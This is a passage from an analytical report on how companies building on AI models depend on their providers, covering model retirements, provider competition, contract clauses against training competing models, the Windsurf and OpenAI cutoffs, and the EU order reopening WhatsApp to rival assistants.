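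OpenAI has mostly kept to the policy. It gave about six months' notice for both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but only three for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which many older products use. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that those two older models would shut down on 14 January, and it gave no safety or compliance reason in its schedule for the shorter notice.

Advance notice matters more as models are retired sooner. The first version of GPT-4 stayed in the API for three years. By the time they are retired, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o will have lasted 29 months, GPT-4.1 will have lasted 21 and GPT-5 only 16. OpenAI announced GPT-5's retirement ten months after releasing it. The recommended replacement can also change while a team is still testing it. In August, Vaughan named GPT-5.6 Sol as the successor to o3, an older reasoning model, but by November OpenAI was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol.

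A model that is better overall can still break parts of a product. Suppose the contract-summary company has 400 test contracts and the old model handles 370 correctly. The new model fixes 20 of the 30 failures but gets 12 contracts wrong that the old one got right. The score rises to 378, but the company now has 12 new faults to find and explain to customers who were satisfied before.

Much of the rewriting is getting easier. OpenAI offers a program that finds and updates code that uses its older Chat Completions interface, then runs the builder's tests, and its Codex agent can move a project to a newer model. Similar agents could help a builder move to a competitor. Agents can't decide whether a new model's different summary is acceptable to a client, so testing is likely to make up a growing share of the work.

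OpenAI usually gives reasons other than safety for retiring a model, although retirement could be a safety measure if the old model were easier to misuse. In an email to customers, posted in *Deprecation notice* (2026), the company cited improving reliability and simplifying the choice of models. Keeping an old model available also takes computing power and staff, which is hard to justify for a few users.

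In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keep the parameters of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, except in extreme cases. The commitment means that Anthropic could bring back a retired model, but it doesn't entitle builders to use that model, even if their products need it. Anthropic's documentation at the time promised customers at least 60 days' notice of a model's retirement.

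### GPT-5 and the removal of choice

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed older models from ChatGPT without warning. Users protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Sam Altman reportedly admitted, "we totally screwed up". OpenAI (2026) later explained that some users needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

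Nzembayie and Urbano, whose study of OpenAI's announcements and users' reactions is discussed in the first section, treat this as a new form of control, which they call "choice removal". Once the old model is gone, customers can no longer compare it with the new one and wait. They have to accept the new model or leave and bear the switching costs. Nzembayie and Urbano argue that OpenAI exploited these costs to make people adopt inferior alternatives.

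Concerns about dependence appeared in none of the events they examined from 2020 and 2021, 60% of those from 2022 and 2023, and 75% of those from 2024. Reactions to forced migrations scored −0.8 on their scale from −1 to +1. Two people coded the material separately and agreed substantially on the reactions, with a kappa of 0.78 to 0.82 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect).

Agreement between coders doesn't establish what OpenAI intended, though, and the company's quick reversal fits a misjudgement at least as well as a strategy. The study covers 32 events over five years, so each period's average is based on only a few. It also mixes two kinds of customer. It quotes a user asking for GPT-4.1 back because developers relied on it, but the model was still available through the API, where it will have stayed for another 17 months. Nzembayie and Urbano say the migration from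 the Assistants API lacked adequate support, although OpenAI gave a year's notice and published a guide.

People who built on ChatGPT had less protection than API customers. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from custom GPTs on 11 March 2026 but kept it in the API, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. GPT-5 also automated some choices that users used to make. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* describes it as a system in which a router sends each request to a fast model or a slower reasoning model. A provider that runs such a router can change which model answers without retiring a model.

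OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, with 15 days' notice. By then only 0.1% of users chose it each day, according to company figures in eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT*. Most users had already switched by choice, which supports OpenAI's claim that the newer models were better for them. API customers also had a financial reason to switch, because GPT-5.1 cost less than GPT-4o for input and the same for output, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*.

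Most customers will voluntarily adopt a new model that is better and no more expensive. Removing the old model therefore mainly affects customers for whom the new one is worse, such as the few who had tuned a product around the old model's behavior. A provider that wanted to save money without exploiting these customers' dependence could keep the old model running and charge them the full cost. OpenAI partly does this by selling some customers dedicated capacity for retired models.

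### When the supplier sells the same product

A company that adapts to every model and interface change can still lose its customers to the AI provider it builds on. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026) warned in June that Anthropic's tools for particular industries threatened companies that build such tools on its models. In July, Semafor named Harvey in law and Figma in design as the main losers. It also reported suspicion of the engineers AI companies send to help customers install their models, because those engineers learn how the customers' businesses work.

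The design company Canva is in a similar position. Its core features compete directly with an application that Anthropic developed, according to 龙's *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, a Chinese summary of a report that The Information published on 17 August 2026. The report raises the question of whether Anthropic and OpenAI will continue to sell their best models to such companies.

It gives three reasons why they might not. Customers could misuse a dangerous model, and competitors could copy it through distillation, which a former Anthropic researcher said was "basically impossible" to prevent completely. The third is commercial. Some investors have warned developers that Anthropic may keep its most advanced technology for its own applications, which could earn more than API sales. Withholding a model for safety would also give the provider an advantage. 龙 notes that neither company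 has to weaken a model for its own products as it does for outside customers.

These are warnings about what the companies might do, and the API business gives them a strong reason not to. Suppose a builder charges each customer $100 a month and pays $40 of it to the provider. If the provider stops selling to the builder and launches its own $100 product, it gives up $40 for every customer who chooses another company's model. The provider comes out ahead only if

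```
share of customers who follow × $100 > $40
```

so more than 40% of them would have to follow. The true threshold would be higher, because the provider would also have to pay for sales and support. Good alternatives make it harder to reach. 龙 adds that Anthropic, as the leading seller of API access, would risk a major antitrust investigation.

Competition from AI providers has not yet done visible, severe harm to the companies that build on their models. A September headline in The Information reported rising revenue at Rogo and Hebbia, which sell AI tools for finance, even as Claude's finance product threatened them. The Information's *Software Firms Discount AI to Keep Customers From Anthropic, OpenAI* lists Figma and Workday among the companies offering discounts on AI products. The discounts hurt these companies' margins, but customers should expect competition to lower prices.

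The Information's *Tech Industry News* reported in spring 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI took 89% of the revenue of 34 leading AI start-ups, a rising share. The other 32 were doing better than that figure suggests. They had about $8.8 billion of a total of nearly $80 billion a year, but the total had grown by 112% in six months. Their revenue therefore grew too, unless Anthropic and OpenAI's share had been below about 77% at the start of that period. Some money is also counted twice, first as a builder's revenue from its customers and again as the provider's revenue when the builder buys access to a model.

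A provider that enters a customer's market with a better or cheaper product is competing normally, even if the customer's business suffers. It is using the customer's dependence on it if it studies the customer's private traffic to design the product, or keeps a stronger model for itself to win.

### How an open protocol can still favour some tools

A provider can also influence this competition through its assistant. Hydari and Muzaffar call the company that runs the assistant an "orchestrator", because it receives the user's request and decides which tools will handle it. Their article responds to investors who advise specialised software companies to "go headless", which means giving up their own interface and letting general assistants call their software as a service.

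Suppose three couriers connect to ChatGPT through MCP. The protocol lets the assistant use any of them, but it doesn't determine which one the assistant tries first when a user writes "send this parcel to Leeds". Hydari and Muzaffar describe three ways in which the orchestrator can use this position:

- It can build the function itself, so that users no longer need the couriers' tools.
- It can change the default choice or the order in which the assistant considers tools, or extend the protocol in ways that suit some companies.
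- It can learn which tools people use, where they fail and which results users correct, then use this to improve its own product.

None of these requires breaking the open standard or signing a contract with the couriers. Large customers often forbid the orchestrator to train on their data, and the main providers' business terms exclude such training by default. The orchestrator can still learn from patterns of use, and outsiders can hardly verify that this stops short of training on the data.

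Hydari and Muzaffar advise companies to keep the parts of a service that someone has to answer for, such as an accountant's signature or the records a court would request. A tool that extracts dates from a contract can safely become a component, because anyone can easily check its output, but one that certifies that a company's accounts are sound should stay inside a system that records who approved what. Customers benefit too, because a firm that moves its approval rules from a controlled system into an assistant's prompts has to maintain and check those prompts later, a burden the article calls "rule debt".

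The argument is based on economic theory and examples, with no measurements of how assistants choose. Researchers could test it by offering an assistant equivalent tools from its provider and from competitors, in random order, and counting how often it picks each. The provider's power over the couriers is limited because they can connect to several assistants, and it is greatest if nearly all their customers use the same one.

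### Why a provider opens or closes its tools

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explain why a provider might help its customers at first and become less helpful later. In the first period, an established provider sets a price and decides how much information and tooling to publish. A builder then adapts the provider's AI model to its product and learns from experience. In the second period, a competitor arrives and the builder decides whether to switch.

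Published tools make the provider's model easier to adapt now, but some also make the competitor's model easier to adapt later. Experience with the first model mostly helps the builder stay. If prices are equal, a simplified version of the second-period choice is

```
the builder stays if A - K < E - R
```

where *A* and *E* are the costs of adapting the established and the new model, *K* is the saving from experience with the established one, and *R* is the saving on the new one from reusing published tools. The following numbers are only an illustration, with *A* and *E* both at 100 and *R* at 50 if the provider publishes everything.

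If the builder has learned little and *K* is 5, it will leave unless *R* is also below 5. Keeping *R* that low would mean publishing almost nothing, which would hurt sales today, so the provider opens everything and charges a high price while it can. Xu and colleagues call this strategy Harvest. If *K* is 30, the provider can keep the builder by holding *R* down to 20, since 70 is less than 80. This strategy, Defend, combines a high price with fewer published tools. When experience matters even more, the provider can choose Dominate, lowering its price to encourage use. That might raise *K* to 45, and the provider could then let *R* rise to 40 and still keep the builder.

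A provider can therefore use a low price and helpful tools to make builders dependent on it. The model also shows how a disclosure law could backfire. If a law forced the provider in the last case to publish everything, *R* would rise to 50 and the builder would leave. The provider would have no reason to keep its early price low, so it would charge more, and the builder might invest less in its product from the start. Xu and colleagues call the result an "openness trap" if this early loss outweighs the later gain from easier switching. The trap can disappear when builders can transfer their experience to another AI model.

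Xu and colleagues also examine what happens if the provider and the builder merge. The merged company has more reason to adapt the model well, but it gives up the chance to use a better-suited competitor. Customers gain when learning is strong but can lose when it is weak. This result doesn't directly apply to Canva's problem, because in their analysis the provider merges with its only builder rather than competing against it.

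The mathematical model holds the basic quality of AI models fixed, but in practice builders often switch because a new AI model is much better. It also leaves out safety, so if a provider withholds reasoning traces or fine-tuning to prevent misuse, the equations would treat this like any other restriction.

### What it costs to stay independent

Multihoming protects a builder only if the second model works before the first becomes unavailable. It also multiplies maintenance. If models last about 16 months, a company using one provider has to replace a model roughly three times every four years, and a company using three providers has to do so about nine times. Many builders may reasonably prefer one main provider and a tested backup.

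An abstraction layer, the internal interface that translates requests for each provider, reduces the rewriting. Nzembayie and Urbano recommend that it cover logging and content screening as well as the model's answers. But the builder has to maintain the layer and may have to give up features that only one provider offers. The layer also helps less if the provider stores the conversations, as OpenAI did with threads. A builder that keeps its own copies of chats, prompts and test results can move them to any provider. In Xu and colleagues' model, this kind of portable experience weakens a provider's hold.

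Training a model is the most expensive defence. According to 龙, Harvey and the coding company Cursor have both begun to train their own models to depend less on Anthropic and OpenAI. They need suitable data, computing power and specialists, and providers' terms restrict training on their models' answers. Starting from an open-weight model costs much less than starting from nothing. Xu and colleagues cite a count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models by August 2026, though this doesn't show how many businesses have left a provider.

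Possible delays to new models give builders another reason to want a reserve. Hornstein reported in September, in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers*, that pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development had worried some start-ups. Even a delay made for good safety reasons can hurt a product that depends on the next model to improve.

Evidence of actual switching is mostly anecdotal. *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, July 2026) described an IT consultancy that had paid Cursor about $200,000 a year for 800 licences. Cursor asked for roughly $1.5 million at renewal and settled for $250,000 after the customer bargained hard. The drugmaker Sanofi faced a price about five times higher, and its digital chief said he might not renew because Claude Code offered a better deal.

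In these cases, the product customers might switch to was a supplier's own. The consultancy also expected to spend at least $10 million with Anthropic in 2026, after almost nothing the year before, so lowering its bill was not its only aim. Other companies moved to open-source harnesses and cut their coding costs by as much as 97%. Large customers can also use one provider's offer to bargain with another. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic's firm stance on discounts has given OpenAI an opportunity.

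In late August, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor, which already combined models from several companies and now had to rely on the alternatives. Within hours, according to The State of AI, Anthropic promised more computing power to support Claude in Cursor.

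## Refusing service to competitors and the response of competition law

When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would stop supplying the coding tool Cursor, Anthropic offered to help. A year earlier, Anthropic had refused to supply Windsurf, another coding tool, and then OpenAI. A company can usually turn customers away because they compete with it. Competition law makes an exception for companies with so much market power that a refusal could shut others out of a market. In June 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the EU's competition rules, used that exception to make Meta reopen WhatsApp's API to other companies' AI assistants.

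### Windsurf and the reported sale to OpenAI

Windsurf makes a code editor that lets programmers choose among several companies' models, and it competes with Anthropic's Claude Code. In spring 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Soon afterwards, Anthropic cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with less than a week's notice, according to Windsurf's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), now on the website of a later owner, Cognition.

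Windsurf could buy some Claude capacity from other companies that host the models, but not enough at such short notice. It removed the Claude 3 models for free and trial users unless they supplied their own Anthropic API key, and it cut the price of using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. The American Bazaar reported that Windsurf already lacked the direct access to Claude 4 that Cursor and other coding tools had.

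Anthropic first said it was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships", according to the news digest *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*. But its co-founder Jared Kaplan said in an interview that the company had cut access largely because of Windsurf's reported sale to OpenAI, and that supplying Claude to OpenAI would be "odd" (Zeff, 2025, *Anthropic co-founder on cutting access to Windsurf*). He also mentioned a shortage of computing power, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Windsurf replied that it had always been willing to pay for the capacity, and that Anthropic's conduct would "harm many in the industry".

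Later events fit Kaplan's first reason better than his second. OpenAI's purchase fell through in July, and Cognition, another coding company, agreed to buy Windsurf instead. Within days, all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic may have had more computing power by then, but it had let Windsurf's users keep using Claude with their own keys all along, and a request uses the same amount of computing power whoever pays for it.

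Anthropic had an understandable commercial reason for caution, since OpenAI might have used Windsurf's Claude traffic to improve its own models. But Anthropic acted on reports of a sale that never happened, and its decision hurt Windsurf's customers. It could have asked Windsurf not to share the traffic with OpenAI, and agreed to end supply only if the sale went through.

### OpenAI loses its own access

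On 29 July 2025, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude*. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare Claude with its own models in areas such as coding, writing and safety. Anthropic spokesperson Christopher Nulty said that OpenAI's technical staff had also been using Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, and called this use "a direct violation of our terms of service".

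OpenAI called its use of Claude "industry standard" and said Anthropic's decision was disappointing. According to Crouse (2025), in *Claude API Controversy*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had used the access for benchmarking and safety improvements. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

Both companies therefore accepted that competitors may test each other's models, but it is hard to separate testing from product development. If OpenAI's engineers found that Claude fixed a certain kind of bug more reliably, they could use the result both as a benchmark and as a guide to improving GPT-5. Nulty complained about OpenAI staff using Claude Code, but he did not accuse the company of training GPT-5 on Claude's answers.

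Losing access to Claude did not visibly harm OpenAI. Its products had never run on Claude, and it released GPT-5 nine days later. When Windsurf lost access, it lost part of the product it sold.

Technology companies had cut off competitors' API access before. Facebook blocked Vine, a short-video application, and Salesforce restricted the APIs of its workplace chat product, Slack (Ali, 2025, *Anthropic cuts OpenAI’s Claude API access over alleged terms-of-service breach*). Facebook's treatment of Vine later became part of a US antitrust case.

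### Contract clauses against competitors

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to use their models to develop competing ones, but the bans differ in scope.

| Provider | What customers may not do without permission | Does the clause cover products that involve no model training? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Use its models or their outputs to help train a model intended as a substitute for OpenAI's models or services | No |
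| Anthropic | Use its services to build a competing product or service, train competing models or resell access | Yes |
| Google | Use the Gemini API to develop models that compete with its services | No |

OpenAI's older *Business Terms* banned customers from using its models' output to develop competing AI models, except for classifiers they kept private and for fine-tuning OpenAI's own models. The policy that took effect in November 2026 covers many more steps in making a model. Customers may not use OpenAI's models to write practice tasks for a substitute model, score its answers or choose its training data. The ban also applies to contractors that prepare such material for someone else, and to answers from OpenAI's models that a customer first collected for another purpose.

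If the contract-summary company asks GPT-6 Sol to grade summaries written by several models, it can use the grades to decide which model to buy, because OpenAI allows evaluation and benchmarking. If it later uses the same grades to train a small model to replace GPT-6 Sol, it probably breaks the policy. The requests would look the same in both cases, so OpenAI could not tell from its own records which rule applied.

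The company might do better with Anthropic, but it would need to ask for permission. Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* lists summarisation tools among those customers may train with Claude's answers, as long as the tools don't compete with Anthropic's models. But the same page prohibits using the answers "as training targets for models", which is the most common way to train a summariser, and requires written permission to train any model.

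The broadest restriction is in Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which forbid customers from using Claude to build "a competing product or service". A literal reading could cover any coding tool that runs on Claude, because Anthropic sells Claude Code. It could also cover more existing customers each time Anthropic enters a new industry. Anthropic clearly doesn't enforce the clause that way, since it supplies Cursor, a competing coding tool, but companies in these markets still depend on Anthropic choosing not to enforce it literally.

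Its contract offers little protection if that restraint ends. Under the current standard terms, Anthropic can suspend a customer that it reasonably believes is breaking the clause, and need only make "reasonable efforts" to notify it in writing. Anthropic can also end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. It accepts no liability for losses caused by a suspension, and a customer that disagrees must try to settle the dispute for 45 days before arbitration. Large customers may negotiate better terms, and Windsurf's contract in 2025 may have been different.

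Anthropic gives a safety reason and a commercial reason for restricting training on Claude's answers. A model trained this way would not have Claude's safeguards, and Anthropic could not monitor how people used it. Anthropic also doesn't want customers to use its investment to build direct competitors. In its usage policy, OpenAI gives only the safety reason.

The safety argument would justify limits on training dangerous models, but these clauses restrict training models that compete with the provider. They bar a competitor with strict safety tests from training on the model's answers, but may allow a careless company to train a tool that the provider has no interest in selling. The two categories overlap in practice, because the models most likely to compete are general-purpose ones, which can also do the most harm. A provider that cared mainly about safety could allow customers to train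 competing models that pass published safety tests.

The clauses also block one way for a builder to stop depending on its provider, which is to train its own model on the provider's answers. Switching providers doesn't help because the others have similar rules. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* contained the ban in 2025, and ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, lists competitive model development among the prohibited uses in *Gemini API Terms of Service*. Anthropic describes such restrictions as standard industry practice.

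### Meta closes WhatsApp to other assistants

In the WhatsApp dispute, AI companies were the ones that depended on another company's API. Businesses use the WhatsApp for Business API to exchange messages with customers. Users could message an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Spain's Luzia, just as they would message a travel agency. The API passed the message to the AI company's server and delivered the reply. The assistants could function without WhatsApp, but it let them reach people who already had the app on their phones.

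On 15 October 2025, Meta banned general-purpose AI assistants from this API. According to PPC Land (2026), the ban covered companies whose main service was AI, but not those that only used AI to support another business. The shop with the refund assistant could have stayed on WhatsApp, but ChatGPT had to leave. Meta applied the rule to new assistants immediately and to existing ones from 15 January 2026, which left its own Meta AI as the only general-purpose assistant.

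The companies that complained to the Commission included the developer of the Poke.com assistant and the French start-up Agentik, according to GDN Online. Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, acted first, ordering Meta on 24 December 2025 to suspend the new terms while it investigated (AGCM, 2025). According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*, the measures the AGCM had proposed would also broadly stop Meta from making Meta AI more prominent in WhatsApp at competitors' expense. Brazil's authority suspended the policy there in January and imposed daily fines of R$250,000.

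The Commission opened its own investigation in December and sent Meta formal objections in February. On 4 March, Meta let the assistants back in but charged them a fee. The Commission objected to the fee in April, held a hearing in May and issued its order on 9 June.

### The Commission's reasoning

An antitrust investigation can take years, but the European Commission can order temporary measures sooner if a company appears "at first sight" to be breaking competition law and waiting would risk serious and irreparable harm to competition. It first used this power under the current rules in 2019, against the chipmaker Broadcom. The Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) gives its reasons for using it a second time, against Meta.

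The Commission first considered whether Meta was dominant, because only a dominant company can break the EU rule the Commission relied on. It found that Meta had, at first sight, dominated consumer communication applications in the European Economic Area since at least January 2023. The law firm Steptoe (2026) notes that the Commission based this finding on WhatsApp's large number of users and on network effects. A messaging application becomes more useful as more of a person's friends join it, which makes it hard for people to switch and for new applications to attract users.

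It then found that the ban was a refusal by Meta to provide access to something "developed for and previously open to third parties". This matters because the EU courts make it easier to prove an abuse when a company closes an interface it built for others than when it declines to share something it built for itself.

Meta could answer that it had reversed the ban in March, so the Commission also had to deal with the fee. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, argued in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that the fee was too high for competitors to sustain and so kept them out just as the ban had. She gave no figures, but suppose Meta charged five cents for each reply. A shop that answered three questions about a parcel would pay 15 cents, while an assistant that sent one user 20 replies a day would pay €30 a month for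 that user, more than a €20 subscription would cover.

Finally, the Commission had to show urgency. It argued that smaller companies could still challenge large ones in the market for AI assistants, but might not be able to later. A company whose assistant gains users early also gains data and income to improve it. Ribera warned that the market could "have tipped" by the end of the investigation, meaning that one company would be too far ahead for others to catch up.

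The Commission gave Meta five working days to restore the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, including free access. Meta has to keep them until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. If it disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties.

### Meta's objections

Meta argued that the assistants didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them and that its fee had restored meaningful access. The Commission published its full decision on 20 October. It rejected all three arguments, according to MLex's summary, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

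The first argument has some merit. Anyone can open ChatGPT in a browser or install its app, and it had hundreds of millions of users without relying on WhatsApp. A small company such as Luzia has more to lose, since people may try a new assistant in an app they already use but never install a separate app for it. The order therefore probably matters most to smaller companies, though OpenAI also benefits.

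Meta publicly complained that the order let OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product free of charge, and called it "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). An assistant that talks to people all day may well cost Meta more than a shop does. But Meta could have charged AI providers for that, and Ribera said Meta had given "no convincing justification" for its changes.

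Anthropic also cited strain on its systems when it restricted outside coding tools. A competition authority could test such claims by checking whether the extra cost of serving the excluded companies justified the price or ban the owner imposed. It could also check whether the owner's own product, which uses the same servers, faced a similar limit.

Meta appealed to the General Court of the EU in August 2026, according to its lawyers at Slaughter and May. An appeal doesn't suspend the order unless the court decides that it should. In 2001, the court took only months to suspend a Commission order that required the data company IMS Health to license a copyrighted format to competitors. The court found the Commission's legal reasoning seriously open to doubt and the harm not irreparable, and the Commission eventually withdrew the order. Meta's position differs in at least one important way,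 because it had let the assistants use its API before closing it.

After the five-day deadline passed, Steptoe wrote that nobody had publicly confirmed whether Meta had restored access. The main investigation continues, where the Commission must meet a higher standard of proof.

### Two European tests

EU courts have long been reluctant to make a dominant company share its property with competitors. In the leading case, *Bronner* (1998), the publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger publisher's home-delivery service. The Court of Justice held that a refusal would be an abuse only if it was likely to eliminate all competition from the company requesting access, had no objective justification, and concerned something indispensable to that company's business.

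The small newspaper could not show that the delivery service was indispensable, because it could send copies by post or sell them in shops, even if that was less convenient. It had to show that a second delivery network would be uneconomic even for a newspaper as large as its competitor's. Showing that a newspaper with few readers could not afford its own network was not enough.

In *Android Auto* (2025), the Court of Justice adopted a test that is easier to meet for some platforms. Android Auto lets drivers use phone applications on a car's screen. The energy company Enel wanted it to work with an application for finding and booking charging stations. Google refused, and Italy's competition authority fined Google about €102 million. The court held that if a dominant company built its platform so that others could use it, refusing access can be an abuse even when access isn't indispensable.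 This applies if access would make the outside application more attractive to consumers and the refusal could harm competition.

The court allowed Google to refuse a connection that was technically impossible or would endanger the platform's security or integrity. If Google merely had not built the connection yet, it had to do so within a reasonable time and could ask for appropriate payment.

Wolters Kluwer's *Did Meta Tie its AI Assistant to WhatsApp?* applies this test to Meta and concludes that Meta would probably have to admit other assistants because it built the business API for outside companies. The article also raises the concern that the ruling could encourage companies to keep their systems closed. A company can still rely on *Bronner* if it has never let outsiders in, but it may not be able to close its platform again after opening it.

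The choice of test could decide the WhatsApp case. Steptoe expects the main investigation to depend on whether access is "genuinely indispensable" for assistants, rather than just useful. Meta can point to browsers and app stores as alternatives if the courts apply *Bronner*, but those alternatives will help it much less if they apply *Android Auto*.

The EU also has the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules in advance for the largest platforms and already covers WhatsApp, but the Commission could not easily use it here. According to Steptoe, none of the Act's obligations fit the case, because its messaging rule requires Meta to connect with other messaging services, not to admit AI assistants to its business API.

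### The narrower duty in the United States

US courts seldom order a monopolist to deal with a competitor. The main exception, *Aspen Skiing* (1985), concerned a company that owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado. For years it sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, but it then ended the arrangement and refused to sell the smaller company lift tickets even at the normal retail price. The smaller company's market share fell from about 20% to 11% over several seasons. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger company, which seemed willing to give up sales to hurt its competitor.

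The court limited this exception in *Trinko* (2004). Customers of a competing telephone company had complained that Verizon gave its competitors poor access to its network. The court held that the alleged conduct did not violate antitrust law, because forced sharing can discourage companies from investing and judges are poorly suited to setting the price and terms of sharing. It described *Aspen Skiing* as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. Verizon had shared its network only because a telecommunications law required it, so it had not ended a voluntary and presumably profitable arrangement.

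In 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Facebook (now Meta) of violating antitrust law by denying competing applications access to its APIs, and by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. Facebook had cut off Vine's API access in 2013, after Vine's owner, Twitter, released a feature for finding Facebook friends.

Judge James Boasberg rejected the API claims in 2021. He held that Facebook could lawfully adopt a general policy of refusing API access to competitors. Cutting off a particular application that already had access might have been illegal, but those events were too old for the court to issue an injunction. He allowed a revised case about the purchases to go ahead, then ruled for Meta in November 2025 because the FTC had not proved that the company still held a monopoly.

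In a separate case, a group of states objected to a Facebook policy that more closely resembles the clauses in AI contracts. Facebook had let developers use its platform only if they didn't build products that competed with its own. In 2023, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case, partly because the policy left developers free to build for other platforms. OpenAI could defend its clause in the same way, since customers may train a competing model as long as they don't use OpenAI's models to do so.

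The EU and US legal systems also work at very different speeds. The Commission ordered Meta to reopen WhatsApp less than eight months after it changed its terms. The FTC sued almost eight years after Facebook cut off Vine, which had closed by then.

### Could the law make a provider sell its model?

A builder that loses access to a model would first have to show that the provider is dominant under European law or has monopoly power under US law. Whether the provider meets that test depends on how the authority defines the market. Anthropic might look dominant in a market limited to the models programmers like best, but much less so in one that includes every model that can write code.

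Authorities often approach this by imagining a small price rise. Suppose a provider raises its price by a fraction *t* and earns a profit margin *m*, as a share of the old price, on each sale. It gains *t* on every sale it keeps and loses *m* on every sale that goes elsewhere, so the rise pays only if

```
share of sales lost < t / (t + m)
```

With a 10% price rise and a 50% margin, the limit is 0.1 / 0.6, or about 17%. If more than 17% of Claude's sales to programmers would go to GPT or Gemini, the authority should normally include those models in the same market. It would then calculate Anthropic's share of that larger market. EU courts generally presume dominance at 50% or more, and US courts usually expect a higher share.

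The public evidence points to a wide market. Windsurf promoted Gemini when it lost access to Claude, and Cursor already offered several companies' models when OpenAI stopped supplying it. The Decoder reported in 2025 that Anthropic was widely considered the leader in coding but that the best models were very close in quality. A builder that is cut off may lose customers but still have several adequate suppliers, which would defeat most claims before a court considered the refusal.

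If one provider became dominant, the choice between the European tests would matter a great deal. *Bronner* would rarely help a builder, because several companies have trained advanced models, and it isn't enough that a start-up couldn't afford to. *Android Auto* fits a builder's situation much better, because a provider designs its API for outside businesses.

The outcome is less clear if the provider keeps its newest model for its own products. The provider could argue that *Bronner* applies because it never opened that model to anyone. A builder could reply that the API is the platform, and that the provider has always added new models to it. The provider's reading would give a dominant provider a legal reason to withhold its best models from the start, instead of selling them and risking a duty to keep supplying them.

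In the United States, Windsurf would have had a weak claim even if Anthropic had been a monopolist. Like the ski company in *Aspen Skiing*, Anthropic ended a voluntary arrangement with a customer that was willing to pay. But it kept selling Claude to Windsurf's users through their own API keys, while the ski company refused even retail sales. If computing power really was scarce, Anthropic could also have sold the same capacity to someone else without necessarily giving up any profit.

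The contract clauses pose a different problem, because their effect comes from several providers having similar ones. A start-up that wants to train on a leading model's answers may find that every supplier forbids it, although none is dominant. Competition authorities can act against an agreement between companies, but similar terms don't prove that one exists. Each provider has an obvious reason to adopt such terms independently, which is to protect its own model.

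### When safety would justify a refusal

A dominant provider in the EU could defend a refusal by showing that it was necessary and proportionate. The security defence in *Android Auto* concerned protecting the platform itself, so a court would have to decide how far it extends to harm that a customer might do to others. A provider that refused GPT-6 Cyber to a company that had failed an identity check would still have a strong case, because the danger is specific, the check is relevant to it, and other customers can qualify.

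Refusing a whole group of competitors would be harder to defend. The provider would need evidence that these companies create a risk it could not control with logging, user identifiers or a limit on certain capabilities. The defence would be weaker still if the provider gave its own product the same capability without similar checks. Safety could also justify refusing one use of a model while allowing others. When Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access but still offered it for safety evaluations, it protected a use with a clear public benefit.

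Neither of the 2025 refusals would test the safety defence well, because the reasons given for both were commercial. Kaplan justified cutting off Windsurf by its expected sale to OpenAI and by limited computing power, and Anthropic justified cutting off OpenAI by its contract. Such reasons are enough for a company that isn't dominant, but a dominant company could not later present them as a safety defence.

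Competition authorities have so far paid more attention to who controls access to AI users and the computing power behind the models. Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* compares the WhatsApp order with the Commission's work on Google, which the Digital Markets Act covers as the owner of Android. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must let competing AI services use the Android features available to Gemini. In the United States, FTC staff studied the cloud companies' partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, and warned in January 2025 that they could make it harder for AI developers to switch cloud supplier. These actions do not give application builders like Windsurf a right to buy access to a model.

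## Resale, copying and substitutes: how long a restriction holds

A provider can withhold its service from a customer, but it can't stop the customer from getting the same capability elsewhere. Another customer with access may resell it, a competitor may copy the capability through distillation, or another company may release an equally good model. Once any of these happens, the restriction mostly affects people who were willing to obey it anyway.

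### Rules about countries and owners

Providers exclude whole regions as well as individual customers. OpenAI does not offer its API in China, Russia or Iran, and it warns that it may suspend accounts that use or resell access from unsupported countries (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, *Real Money, Fake Models*, 2026).

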